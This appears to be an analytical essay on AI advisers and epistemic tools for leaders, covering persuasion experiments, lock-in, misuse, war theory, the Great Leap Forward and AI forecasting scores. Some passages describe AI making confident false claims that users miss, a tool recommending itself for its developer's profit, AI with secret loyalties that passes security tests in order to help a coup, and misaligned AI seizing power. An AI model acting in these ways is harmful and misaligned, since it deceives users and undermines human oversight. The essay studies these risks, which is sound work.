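AI's lead came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. An AI limited to roughly human length and speed only tied with the coached debaters, and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups of humans and AI systems, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

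Participants were almost completely unable to notice their partner's false claims. The share of claims that were false had a correlation of 0.05 with participants' sense that the partner had lied. Participants also felt they had learned a lot from false claims, just as they did from true ones.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that decisions about less than a pound may be weak evidence about real donations. The effects also faded. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect on the people who answered a second survey had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human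 persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, there was no detectable effect on donations either.

All these AI systems had instructions to persuade, so the experiments don't show that a tool designed to inform people would mislead them. But they suggest that users would be a poor safeguard if it did. A briefing with forty confident claims is the sort of text that persuades people whether or not the claims are true. The head of government is better placed to catch errors than a survey participant, because he has staff who can check some of the claims and can spend more than 14 minutes on them.

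The evidence on informing people is more encouraging. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised trials with 2,858 people in which chatbots and search engines increased knowledge of political issues by almost the same amount. This held even when the researchers prompted the chatbots to be more persuasive, according to the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that carried out much of this work. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey likewise found that Americans learned roughly as much about crime rates and vaccine safety from ChatGPT as from Google. But these were questions with known answers, where one would expect epistemic misalignment to be mildest.

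Others doubt that AI persuasion works outside experiments at all. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of it in the American midterm elections and found hardly any. One campaign that sent voters messages from AI chatbots got replies from 1.7% of them. Tadepalli thinks this is because people in experiments have agreed to pay attention and real voters have not. This is probably right about voters, but somebody who consults an AI adviser has also agreed to pay attention, perhaps every day for years. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would make the effects last or grow.

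### Evaluation by outsiders

Users who can't detect bad advice need someone else to check it. Finnveden suggested in his Forethought essay that an independent organisation should evaluate how truthful popular AI systems are. Forethought's later sketch of public scores for AI systems includes a test of what it calls "pedantic mode". Evaluators would list every claim a careful reader could take a model to be making, check each against sources, and penalise any that could be read as false. They would also change their methods from time to time so that developers couldn't simply train for the test.

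Researchers have already tried part of this. For their 2025 persuasion study, Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI system with web access rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, which shows that outsiders can measure factual accuracy on a large scale. The permanent organisation and public scores described in these essays are still proposals.

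Nobody seems to have an equivalent for conceptual advice. Forethought says it has no clear picture of the solution, but it recommends theoretical work on what calibration means where there is no ground truth, and research on self-play, in which a model improves by competing with copies of itself. Self-play works well in board games because the rules determine who has won. In philosophy, researchers would first need a reason to think that the winning argument is usually correct.

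When a reader asked whether people would trust the underlying models not to be subtly biased, a reply on Forethought's newsletter said that developers would partly find out as they went along and could then fix problems. That is a reasonable answer for ordinary faults but a poor one for epistemic misalignment, where the danger is that nobody finds out.

### Trust that is hard to withdraw

People adopt tools they trust and come to trust tools that everyone uses. Suppose a legislature buys an AI fact-checker that is better than nothing but misses many false claims. Within a few years the staff know how to use it, the courts cite it and newspapers quote its ratings. When a much better one comes out, the staff ask their existing system to compare the two, and it recommends itself because its developer makes money when customers stay.

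Forethought thinks this kind of mediocre early winner is perhaps more likely than a tool secretly designed to promote an agenda. It worries most about tools that track misinformation, because whoever decides what counts as true for millions of people has enormous influence. Building such tools well currently takes editorial judgment, which responsible people tend to have more of. If AI takes over the research and development, computing power will matter more, which irresponsible people can also buy.

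Widespread trust in one tool can be dangerous even if the tool is good. Suppose three agencies independently review each new weapon, and each agency's staff miss 20% of serious dangers. All three will miss the same danger only 0.8% of the time. If they all start to rely on one AI adviser that misses 5%, each agency will miss far fewer dangers than before, but all three will now miss the same danger 5% of the time. Human experts also share blind spots, so the real difference would be smaller, but a government could still become less safe even though each of its agencies had improved.

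Forethought's main remedy is to make the tools open to inspection, so that people can settle disputes over which to trust by looking at how each reached its answers. Its most ambitious design is provenance tracing. The software would first split documents into single claims and label each as new or cited, and as fact or opinion, then follow the citations. When rating sources, it would look for conflicts of interest and for groups of sources that only cite one another. The results would go into public databases that other tools could build on. Critics of a rating could then point to the link they think is wrong, instead of arguing about the reputation of whoever published the rating.

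X has tried a limited version of this openness by publishing the algorithm and data behind Community Notes. There are early prototypes of software that scores public figures' reliability, but provenance tracing for the whole internet is only a design. Openness works better against secretly manipulative tools than against mediocre ones, because customers may know a rival is better and still find it too much trouble to switch.

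Early adoption of good tools is supposed to deal with that problem. Some tool will have the advantage of being first, and Forethought points out that it may be a bad one if everyone who worries about lock-in holds back. X has tried early adoption with its AI-written notes, but it may be harder elsewhere. One reader of the announcement by Cotton-Barratt and colleagues objected that browser extensions, an obvious way to deliver notes and highlighting across the internet, are almost never widely adopted.

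People who build a tool early may wrongly think theirs is the good one. This matters little for short-range forecasting, because a bad record will soon show. But with conceptual advice, early adoption could lock in a misaligned tool before anyone can tell that it is misaligned, and Forethought worries about such tools catching on too easily. It makes sense to adopt forecasting tools quickly and to be much slower with anything that advises people on what to value.

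### An advantage that grows

Good tools can also do harm if too few people have access to them. An AI company might keep its best forecasting system to itself and use it to predict which export rules governments will adopt. It could make money from those predictions, buy more chips and train an even better forecaster, all without deceiving anyone. Forethought calls this epistemic power concentration. The same advantage would help a government that wanted to harm its opponents.

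The strategy may widen the lead that people with the most advanced AI models have over anyone trying to restrain them. In his essay for Forethought, Finnveden expects these people to have a big advantage in building epistemic tools. He wants to impress them with the tools' potential as soon as possible, because he especially cares that their decisions are well informed. This is sensible, since their mistakes could be the most dangerous.

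Equal access would not fully solve the problem. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides in a dispute use the same AI systems, power may shift to the suppliers, who can decide which positions their models will argue for. On the other hand, persuasive AI need not be expensive. In the 2025 experiments, choosing the best reply made a small open-source model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. That weakens the leading companies' monopoly but also makes persuasive AI available to anyone who wants to misuse it.

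Forethought proposes that organisations whose incentives match the public interest should build the tools. Incentives affect thousands of small design decisions, and a company that used its own profits as a training signal could bias a model without recognising it. But a developer also needs a lot of computing power. Forethought admits that few organisations may have both the computing power and the right incentives, and it doesn't name one that does. Its compromise is for poorer, more public-spirited organisations to evaluate the tools that richer ones build. The UK AI Security Institute's support for the persuasion experiments is roughly an example of this, though that work tested models in general and not products for advising leaders.

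### Forgetting how to check

Dependence on AI advice would make the other risks worse. A defence ministry's analysts might rely on an AI adviser for ten years to estimate how a rival will react, because its estimates are usually better than theirs. Over that time the older analysts would retire, and the younger ones would never have made such an estimate themselves. If the adviser then got one badly wrong, nobody left at the ministry would have the experience to notice.

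Forethought asserts this risk without giving evidence, and doesn't suggest a specific remedy. As a simple precaution, analysts could write down their own estimates before seeing the adviser's. This would keep them in some practice and let the ministry check whether their judgment was getting worse. But it would take some time, which an official in a crisis might not be willing to spend.

### Deliberate abuse and vicious circles

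None of the harms so far requires bad intentions, but Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* describes several that do. People could use AI to mass-produce propaganda, to discredit or sabotage tools that help others understand events, or to monitor private communications and punish dissent. They could also bury the truth under other accurate information. For example, a ministry that wanted to hide the weak test behind its missile sensors might publish three hundred readable, accurate reports on other aspects of sensor design. One reader of the essay observed that adding noise can work even if nobody believes a falsehood, because people correctly recognise that they can no longer tell what is true, so they stop trying and side with their own group.

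Most of this could happen even if nobody built epistemic tools, so the strategy would not be responsible for all of it. But some tools would directly help the abuser. A propagandist could revise his drafts until a rhetoric highlighter no longer flagged anything. And if every official consulted the same AI adviser, a leader with access to its records would know which of them doubted his orders.

Early damage could be hard to repair if, as Finnveden argues, bad methods of inquiry reinforce themselves. Forethought gives the example of Scientology, which treats psychiatry's rejection of its claims as evidence of a conspiracy. AI adds new ways for this to happen. Developers train models partly on text that earlier models wrote, so errors can pass from one generation to the next. Early systems also shape what users expect. If people get used to flattering advisers, they may not want any other kind,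 which would limit what companies can sell later.

Two things have limited this sort of decline in the past. Distorting a society's beliefs took many willing accomplices, who became harder to find as the distortion grew more blatant. People also adapted, by losing trust in bad sources and finding new ways to check claims. Forethought fears that AI will weaken both limits, since automated workers can replace the accomplices and beliefs may change faster than institutions can respond. Some limits would remain, because people are not infinitely suggestible and can often compare what they hear with reports from other countries. A propagandist who trained his own AI on the public information he had distorted might even mislead himself. But he might instead keep a reliable system for his own use, and Forethought is unsure which is more likely.

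The same loops can also make things better, and some tools are easier to defend than to attack. If politicians learn that software will flag their rhetoric, they will switch to subtler language, but they will struggle to fake the origin of a statistic. This is a reason to build tools that trace where information comes from before tools that mainly produce persuasive judgments.

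## Whether catastrophic misuse comes from poor judgment or conflicting interests

Accurate advice helps a principal avoid results he doesn't want, but it also helps him cause harm he intends. Whether epistemic tools would prevent more catastrophes than they cause therefore depends on how many catastrophic orders come from people who would withdraw them if they understood the consequences.

### The full-information test

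Misuse is error-driven if the principal would not give the order were he fully informed. It is interest-driven if he would still give it, because he accepts the harm to others for the sake of something he wants. The head of government who orders the missile network but would be horrified by an accidental exchange is making an error. If he ordered it so that he could strike the rival first, knowing that millions would die, better advice would only make the strike more effective.

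"Fully informed" should mean knowing the best estimates available at the time, not how every gamble will turn out. Suppose a ruler knows that a weapon has a 5% chance of killing everyone, himself included, and builds it anyway. By this standard his order was interest-driven, because he already knew the 5% and no adviser could have told him more. If "fully informed" included knowing the outcome, and the weapon did kill everyone, his order would count as an error, since he would certainly have stopped had he known. Almost every disaster that harms the person who caused it would then count as an error.

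Finnveden is surely right that hardly anyone powerful wants extinction. But some powerful people might accept a small chance of it in return for a large advantage, and a calibrated forecast would not stop them. This possibility weakens his claim that most extinction risk comes from "unforced errors".

A principal can also be both ignorant of a harm and indifferent to it. A dictator may not know that his new factory will poison a province, and may not care when he finds out. Under the test, this misuse is interest-driven, because telling him about the harm would not change his decision.

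### When everyone means well

Errors could do enormous damage even if every principal wanted the best for humanity. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers projects that affect everyone and that any one of several people can carry out without the others' consent. Each person goes ahead if they estimate that the project would benefit the common good. Whether the project happens therefore depends on the most optimistic estimate rather than the average one, so harmful projects go ahead too often, a problem called the unilateralist's curse.

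If each of N people has a probability p of mistaking a harmful project for a beneficial one, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose four governments each have an obedient AI that could cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the atmosphere. The project's true value is −1, and each government's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each government then has a 16% chance of thinking the project beneficial, and the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. With twenty such governments, the chance would be about 97%.

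Something similar happened in Australia. It had almost no wild rabbits in the mid-nineteenth century, although many people could have introduced them. In 1859 a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Obedient AI would probably make the curse worse. As the technology became cheaper, more principals could carry out such projects, and fewer of them would need engineers who might object.

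An AI adviser could explain the curse, and how to correct for it, to a principal who had never heard of it. This requires no new facts about the project. In an auction, the winner is often the bidder who has overestimated the prize most, so a sensible bidder offers less than his own estimate. A principal in the same position should ask what the project is probably worth if he is the only one who thinks it worth doing. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, under certain assumptions about how good such projects usually are, each of four people should act only if his estimate exceeds 1. In the example above, this would reduce the risk from 50% to about 9%.

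Voting would do even better in this example. If the project needed the support of at least three of the four governments, the harmful version would go ahead only 1.4% of the time. To do as well without a vote, advice would have to cut each government's chance of error from 16% to less than 0.4%. But the vote would also block about 12% of projects with a true value of +1. Without it, at least one government would almost certainly carry out such a project.

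It might even help if all four governments used the same adviser. Any one of them can cause the problem, so the risk is higher when their errors are independent. If all four always made the same mistake, the risk would be 16% instead of 50%. By contrast, shared errors are dangerous when three agencies check the same weapon, because all three then miss a problem that any one of them could have caught.

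*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects to treating the unilateralist's curse as something that affects all agents, since sufficiently rational ones can allow for it. Bostrom and colleagues agree about ideally rational agents but doubt that people can usually do the calculation. This is a point in favour of AI advisers that can do it.

Another objection is that people who act alone have often done good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* cites Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history does not clearly support their advice to conform. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the documents presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so a vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures,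 and that a fair vote might have included the public.

The model assumes that everyone cares only about the common good, so it shows that a catastrophe doesn't require selfishness, but not that selfish catastrophes are rare. It is also a limited argument for advice, because people often still disagree about a project after a thorough briefing and a joint discussion, as Bostrom and colleagues note. Someone may know all the facts and sincerely believe that cooling the planet is worth ruining the monsoon. By the full-information test, their order is interest-driven, even though they gain nothing from it personally.

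### When the principal accepts the harm

Better alignment can make an ill-intentioned principal more dangerous. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls this the bad principal problem. An aligned system is more useful to such a principal, who is also less likely to hold back from using it for fear of an accident. A totalitarian government, for instance, could use one to watch its citizens and entrench its power.

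The measures Guest and colleagues recommend against a malicious principal would work equally well if he understood exactly what he was doing, and they don't include reasoning with him. Guest and colleagues want governments to keep malicious people away from large computing facilities and to license the development of powerful AI. They want developers to protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can cheaply make a version that obeys him instead. In 2023, removing most of the safety features from a language model took a few hundred dollars and an ordinary computer. They also recommend criminal penalties and making society harder to attack.

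They acknowledge in a footnote that misuse could reasonably include cases where someone tries to act ethically but is mistaken about how. Licences and security would do less to prevent those cases, because a government that looks responsible would receive a licence.

Coups are the clearest example of misuse that comes from conflicting interests. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways in which advanced AI could let a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into AI systems, so that military robots pass security tests and later take part in a coup. Or a few insiders could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

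In each case the plotter wants the result. An adviser that foresees consequences would help him choose the right moment, predict who will resist and avoid the mistakes that have made many coups fail. Finnveden, who emphasises unforced errors, also helped write the coups report. The two positions are consistent, since people who would hate an AI takeover might still like to take over themselves.

Someone who plots a coup with AI may still be making a mistake. According to a comment on the report's online version, the plotter would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because he would have to trust the AI with the coup and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. An honest adviser might deter him by explaining this risk. But that would work only if he had reason to doubt the AI's loyalty, so if developers make AI reliably obedient, a fully informed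 plotter has one less reason to stop.

Much less villainous people can also accept too much risk. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley" of systems that are safe enough to benefit their developer but too dangerous for society. Developers don't deploy very unsafe systems, because those would be bad for them too, and very safe systems are good for everybody.

For example, suppose a company would gain $50 billion by deploying a system, and a catastrophe would cost it its entire $200 billion value. If it cares only about its average profit, it will deploy at any risk below 25%. If society would gain $100 billion from deployment and lose $20 trillion in a catastrophe, the company shouldn't deploy at any risk above 0.5%. When the risk is between 0.5% and 25%, the company will deploy when it shouldn't, even if it is fully informed.

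Better information could even cause the catastrophe here. The company would hold back if it wrongly believed the risk was 30%, but deploy if a forecaster correctly told it the risk was 10%. Making the company liable for more of the damage, or requiring a licence, would change its decision in a way that advice alone could not.

### Wars between leaders who would rather have peace

Some disasters come from neither ignorance nor a wish to do harm. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) is the best-known account in political science of how this can happen. Fearon starts with the puzzle of why two rational states would ever fight, since war is destructive and both should always prefer to agree beforehand on roughly what the war would have decided.

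Suppose two states are disputing something worth $100, and fighting would cost each $20. If they are equally strong, each can expect $50 − $20 = $30 from a war. Any division that gives both more than $30 is better for both than fighting. Rational states can still fail to agree on such a division, and Fearon thinks only two explanations for this are really convincing.

First, leaders know things about their own strength and resolve that their rivals don't. If each side is certain that it would win, each expects $80 from a war, and no division of $100 will give both that much. They could correct the mistake by sharing what they know, but a state that wants a better deal has an incentive to exaggerate its strength and resolve.

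In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave this little weight because they expected Russia to bluster whether or not it meant to fight. Ten years earlier, Russia's leaders had been almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at about even. Japan had much better intelligence, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe an announcement that Japan's army was good, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia counter the plan.

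The second explanation is a commitment problem, in which both sides know everything relevant and still can't trust each other to keep an agreement. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than face a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise.

This can happen between states when attacking first is a big advantage. Let a state's chance of winning be 75% if it attacks first and 25% if its rival does, with the same stakes and costs as before. Each state expects $75 − $20 = $55 from a surprise attack, so each needs at least $55 to keep the peace, and there is only $100 to divide. If the figures were 65% and 35%, each would need only $45 and a stable agreement would be possible. More generally, peace of this kind fails when

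(chance of winning if it attacks first) − (chance of winning if attacked first) > sum of both sides' costs of fighting

where the costs are fractions of what is at stake.

A declining state faces a similar difficulty. Suppose the two states are equal today, but in two years one will have AI that makes it certain to win a war. The rising state might promise to take only $60 later and leave its rival $40, which both would prefer to the $30 each can expect from a war now. But once it had the AI, nothing would force it to keep that promise. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory to this situation and finds a significant risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops artificial superintelligence, mainly because of commitment problems.

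Military analysts who have the same facts may still reach different conclusions because war is so complicated. Fearon considers this an entirely plausible cause of war, but he sets it aside and doesn't count it as a fully rational explanation. AI advisers could do more about this cause than any other, because better forecasting would bring analysts' estimates closer together.

AI for epistemics would help less when states keep secrets from each other. One state's AI adviser can estimate how much a rival is bluffing, but the rival's adviser can recommend a more convincing bluff. States would still need an outside check, such as the AI arms inspectors that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest, to verify each other's claims.

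With a commitment problem, a forecast alone may do harm, because a declining state that learns its rival will overtake it may attack when it might otherwise have waited. Advice helps only if it leads the two sides to change the situation. For example, missiles that can survive a surprise attack reduce the rival's gain from striking first. The rising state could also let inspectors into its data centres or give up some of its computing power before it becomes dominant. An adviser can suggest these measures, but both governments have to carry them out.

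In these cases, each leader would give the order even with perfect information, so the full-information test classes the order as interest-driven. Understanding the catastrophe would therefore not be expected to stop them, but it would be misleading to say they want it, because both would prefer an enforceable agreement. Fearon also mentions leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, which is interest-driven in the ordinary sense. He thinks such cases are very important in practice but leaves them out of his theory.

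### The Great Leap Forward

Catastrophes often combine poor judgment with conflicting interests. In 1958 Mao Zedong began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China rapidly and move its farmers into communes. Local officials competed to report enormous harvests, many of them fictitious, and the state took grain from the countryside as if the reports were true. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, give a range of 16.5 to 45 million deaths in the famine that followed.

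"The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959–1961" finds that the countryside as a whole kept enough food that a shortage alone cannot explain why the famine was so severe. An earlier version of the paper estimated that China produced almost three times as much food in 1959 as its people needed to survive. The paper also finds that rural death rates were higher where farmers produced more food per person, but only in the famine years.

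Their explanation is that the government demanded a larger share of grain from productive regions and could not adjust its demands when a harvest was poor. Suppose that two regions each need 100 tonnes of grain. The government expects one to grow 300 tonnes and takes 180, and expects the other to grow 130 and takes 20. In a normal year, both have enough left. If both harvests fall by a quarter, the first region grows 225 tonnes and keeps 45, while the second grows 97.5 and keeps 77.5. The famine is worse in the more productive region, even though the two regions together grew 322.5 tonnes and needed only 200.

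This explanation doesn't require false reports, since honest officials with a slow and rigid system could have produced the same pattern. But false reports made correction much less likely.

In July 1959 Mao's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned him about the campaign's failures in a letter. Mao denounced Peng in front of the party leadership, dismissed him and began a purge of people accused of similar views, all before the deadliest year of the famine.

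The test gives different results for 1958 and 1959. Mao probably would not have launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 if he had known that tens of millions would starve, since he wanted a strong and prosperous China. By the summer of 1959, he had evidence that something was badly wrong and treated it as an attack on his authority. He may still not have expected a famine on this scale, but he had made sure that few people would dare to tell him, probably in part to protect his own position.

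Interests can therefore produce errors. An AI adviser could have compared the harvest reports with rainfall, seed and what a field can yield, and might have exposed the lies within months. Unlike the officials who inflated their figures, it would have had no career to protect. But a leader who dismisses his defence minister for a critical letter can also replace an AI adviser whose advice he dislikes. An AI adviser would have had the best chance of helping in 1958, before the campaign's success became a test of loyalty.

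Even a warning that Mao believed would not have been enough unless the government could quickly change its demands and stop collecting the grain.

### When AI changes what the principal wants

Both halves of the test assume that the principal has settled values and that the only question is whether his order serves them. Wei Dai has argued that an aligned AI could damage the principal's values while trying to help him.

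A machine learning model that works well on inputs like its training data may behave absurdly on unfamiliar ones, and an attacker can search for inputs that fool it. Dai suspects that human values have a similar weakness. People formed them in a narrow range of situations, and outside that range their moral judgments may be close to random.

An obedient AI could put its principal in situations where his judgment is unreliable. It might give him new powers faster than his moral thinking can develop. It might offer him pleasures that part of him can't resist, like a far stronger version of addictive video games. Or he might sincerely ask it for the best arguments on some moral question and get one that is wrong but extremely persuasive. While trying to find out what he most wants, the AI could in effect be searching for inputs that make his judgment fail.

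Dai gives the example of someone who finds that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem conscious. Is it wrong to switch the game off? Does it help to save it first, if nobody will ever run it again? What if an identical copy is running elsewhere? Few people have reliable intuitions about this. Leaving the game on forever isn't obviously the safe choice, because it might use resources that could do more good elsewhere.

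The test's result can depend on whether it is applied to a person's current views or his earlier ones. Suppose the head of government has ruled for ten years with an AI that satisfies every request. He asks it whether elections still serve any purpose, and it finds an argument that convinces him they don't. He abolishes them, fully aware of the consequences. By the test, this counts as interest-driven, because he has all the facts and would give the order again. But ten years earlier the order would have appalled him, and the argument that changed his mind may have been a bad one.

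Other people's AI could also do this to him deliberately. Dai thinks attackers would have the advantage, because an AI can easily learn from whether its target has changed his mind, while a defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion. Finnveden makes a related point in his essay for Forethought, where he argues that it is easier to measure whether an AI has persuaded someone than whether it has persuaded them of something true.

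One reason for less pessimism is that people can reason explicitly as well as intuitively, and explicit reasoning has worked in environments very unlike the ones humans evolved in. Another is that instinct can correct reasoning. Someone whose grand theory implies he should kill a whole class of people may feel strongly that this is wrong, and he should take that feeling seriously. Dai accepts that reasoning and instinct check each other but points out that they sometimes fail together, especially when a person wants to believe the conclusion.

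Epistemic tools might protect a leader from this problem by helping him examine an argument from many sides, or cause it by giving him the most convincing argument they can find. Facts alone would not help him much, because he isn't mistaken about any. He could take precautions that don't rely on the tools, such as writing down in advance which changes of mind would alarm him and delaying irreversible orders until people who haven't heard the same arguments have considered them.

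### A break-even calculation

A little arithmetic shows how the two kinds of misuse trade off. Let E be the number of error-driven catastrophes expected without epistemic tools, and I the number of interest-driven ones. Suppose that the tools prevent a fraction r of the former and, by making bad principals more competent, increase the latter by a fraction k. They do more good than harm if

r × E > k × I, or equivalently E / I > k / r

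If r = 0.4 and k = 0.1, for example, the tools help when there is more than one error-driven case for every four interest-driven ones. If 20 of 100 expected catastrophes were error-driven, the tools would prevent eight and cause eight. If 50 were error-driven, they would prevent 20 and cause five.

These figures are invented, and the conclusion changes a lot if they do.

| Errors prevented (r) | Interest-driven cases added (k) | Ratio E / I needed | Share of cases that must be error-driven |
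|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 1/4 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 | 75% |

One might expect the last row if careless leaders ignored their advisers while careful villains used them every day. The first row might be realistic if advisers were good at giving warnings but little help in carrying out a plot.

The calculation also treats all catastrophes as equally bad. If interest-driven catastrophes did three times as much harm on average as error-driven ones, perhaps because a dictatorship supported by AI could last for centuries, the required ratio would triple. With r = 0.4 and k = 0.1, it would rise from one quarter to three quarters.

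But k could be negative. If legislators, courts and journalists used the tools to catch bad principals more often than the principals used them to avoid being caught, the tools would reduce both kinds of misuse, and the ratio would no longer matter.

The formula needs separate terms for wars caused by commitment problems and for changes in the principal's values. Forecasts could make either worse, while help with inspection or reflection could make them less likely. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing epistemic tools than for judging them overall. A system that looks for disastrous side effects in any plan probably has a higher r and a lower k than one that writes the plan, so developers have good reason to build it first and share it more widely.

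### How to estimate the numbers

Historians could estimate the ratio of error-driven to interest-driven cases by reviewing past famines, wars and industrial disasters and asking what each leader knew, when he knew it and what he did next. The best evidence is how he acted once the consequences were clear. A leader who reversed the policy as soon as he believed the reports had probably made a mistake, while one who continued it and hid the results probably accepted them. Many cases would be as mixed as the Great Leap Forward, so two historians should classify each one independently. Their disagreements would show how much the estimate depends on judgment.

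Such a count would have biases. Leaders destroy records and later claim that nobody told them. History books leave out most failed plots and most disasters that good advice prevented. The past ratio may also not hold under obedient AI. Selfish leaders have often failed because they needed other people's cooperation, so the share of interest-driven cases could rise once they no longer need it.

War games could be used to roughly estimate r. Researchers could give teams of experienced officials a simulated crisis with a hidden route to disaster, randomly assign an AI adviser to some of the teams, and compare how often teams with and without one take that route. They should include scenarios in which the adviser's warning is politically unwelcome, because an official who accepts good advice in a neutral exercise may reject it when it threatens their career.

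To estimate k, they could ask other teams to seize power or evade an inspection in a simulation, again with and without the adviser. The defending teams should sometimes have the adviser too, since the result that matters is the one when both sides use the tools. Players in a game don't risk prison or death, so they may attempt plots that real officials would not. The comparison would still be useful for finding which features of an adviser help a plotter most. Developers could then restrict those features before giving the system to people whose intentions they can't check.

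## Whether a scored track record can justify trust in an AI adviser

An accurate warning achieves nothing if the head of government doesn't believe it, and he has good reason to doubt an AI adviser that has never shown it can predict anything. The obvious remedy is for the adviser to forecast thousands of events, so that anyone can later compare its probabilities with what happened. On questions that resolve within a few months, AI forecasters now score about as well as the best human forecasters. It is much less clear how far those scores justify believing an adviser about a war, a coup or an untested AI system.

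### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

The usual measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between an adviser's probabilities and the outcomes. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If an adviser says 90% ten times and is right nine times, it scores

(9 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.09

A second adviser gives every event a 50% chance. Half of the events happen, so it is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25, but its forecasts don't help its user tell which events are more likely. It lacks resolution, the degree to which a forecaster's probabilities separate events that happen from events that don't.

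A standard formula shows how the two qualities combine:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

The calculation first groups together all forecasts with the same stated probability. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between how often each group's events happened and how often events happened overall (f). Uncertainty is f × (1 − f), so it depends only on the questions.

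Suppose an adviser forecasts the outcomes of a hundred border disputes, half of which lead to fighting. It gives fifty of them a 90% chance of fighting, and 45 of those lead to fighting. It gives the other fifty a 10% chance, and five of those do. Its miscalibration is zero, its resolution is 0.4² = 0.16 and the uncertainty is 0.25, so its Brier score is 0 − 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.09. If it had said 99% and 1% instead, its score would have been only slightly worse, at about 0.098. But a leader who relied on its 1% forecasts would have faced ten times the risk he expected.

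The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honest forecasts. If an event's real probability is p and the adviser says q, its expected score is p(1 − p) + (p − q)², which is lowest when q equals p. Developers can therefore train a system on Brier scores without teaching it to distort its forecasts, as long as every forecast eventually gets a score.

A good score can also come from easy questions. In a tournament that the forecasting platform Metaculus ran in early 2026, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "no". A program that forecast a 33% chance of "yes" on every question would have scored about 0.22. The problem is worse for rare disasters. If a type of disaster happens 3% of the time, an adviser that always forecasts 0% scores 0.030, while one that always forecasts 3% scores 0.029. A leader should therefore ask how much better the adviser did than a simple rule on the same questions.

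### How good AI forecasters are now

AI forecasting has improved quickly. In 2024, *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi et al.) reported a system that came close to human forecasters but did not match them. Two years later, the best systems performed about as well in several tests as superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

One of these tests is ForecastBench, which scores forecasts of events that haven't happened yet. Its market questions come from platforms where people bet on events or estimate their chances. Its dataset questions come from templates filled in with figures such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' accuracy was no longer statistically distinguishable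 from that of superforecasters. The leading system, built by Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

Metaculus makes a more recent comparison in its FutureEval tournaments. In spring 2026, a team of ten people with excellent records on the platform, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answered 99 of the 297 questions it set for AI forecasting bots. The questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public by mid-March. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it, while the bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus formed a team of the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so that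 a bot couldn't get in through luck on the shared ones.

For a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / Pros' probability for what happened)

If the bots gave 50% to the actual outcome and the Pros gave 60%, the bots score −18. The bots averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for summer 2026. Neither the spring nor the summer gap was statistically significant, but four individual Pros still beat every individual bot that summer.

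On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to the public, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the AI's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The contest's questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

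| Test | Horizon | Human comparison | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, July 2026 | Mostly short among questions resolved so far | Superforecasters' predictions from 2024 | Several systems about level |
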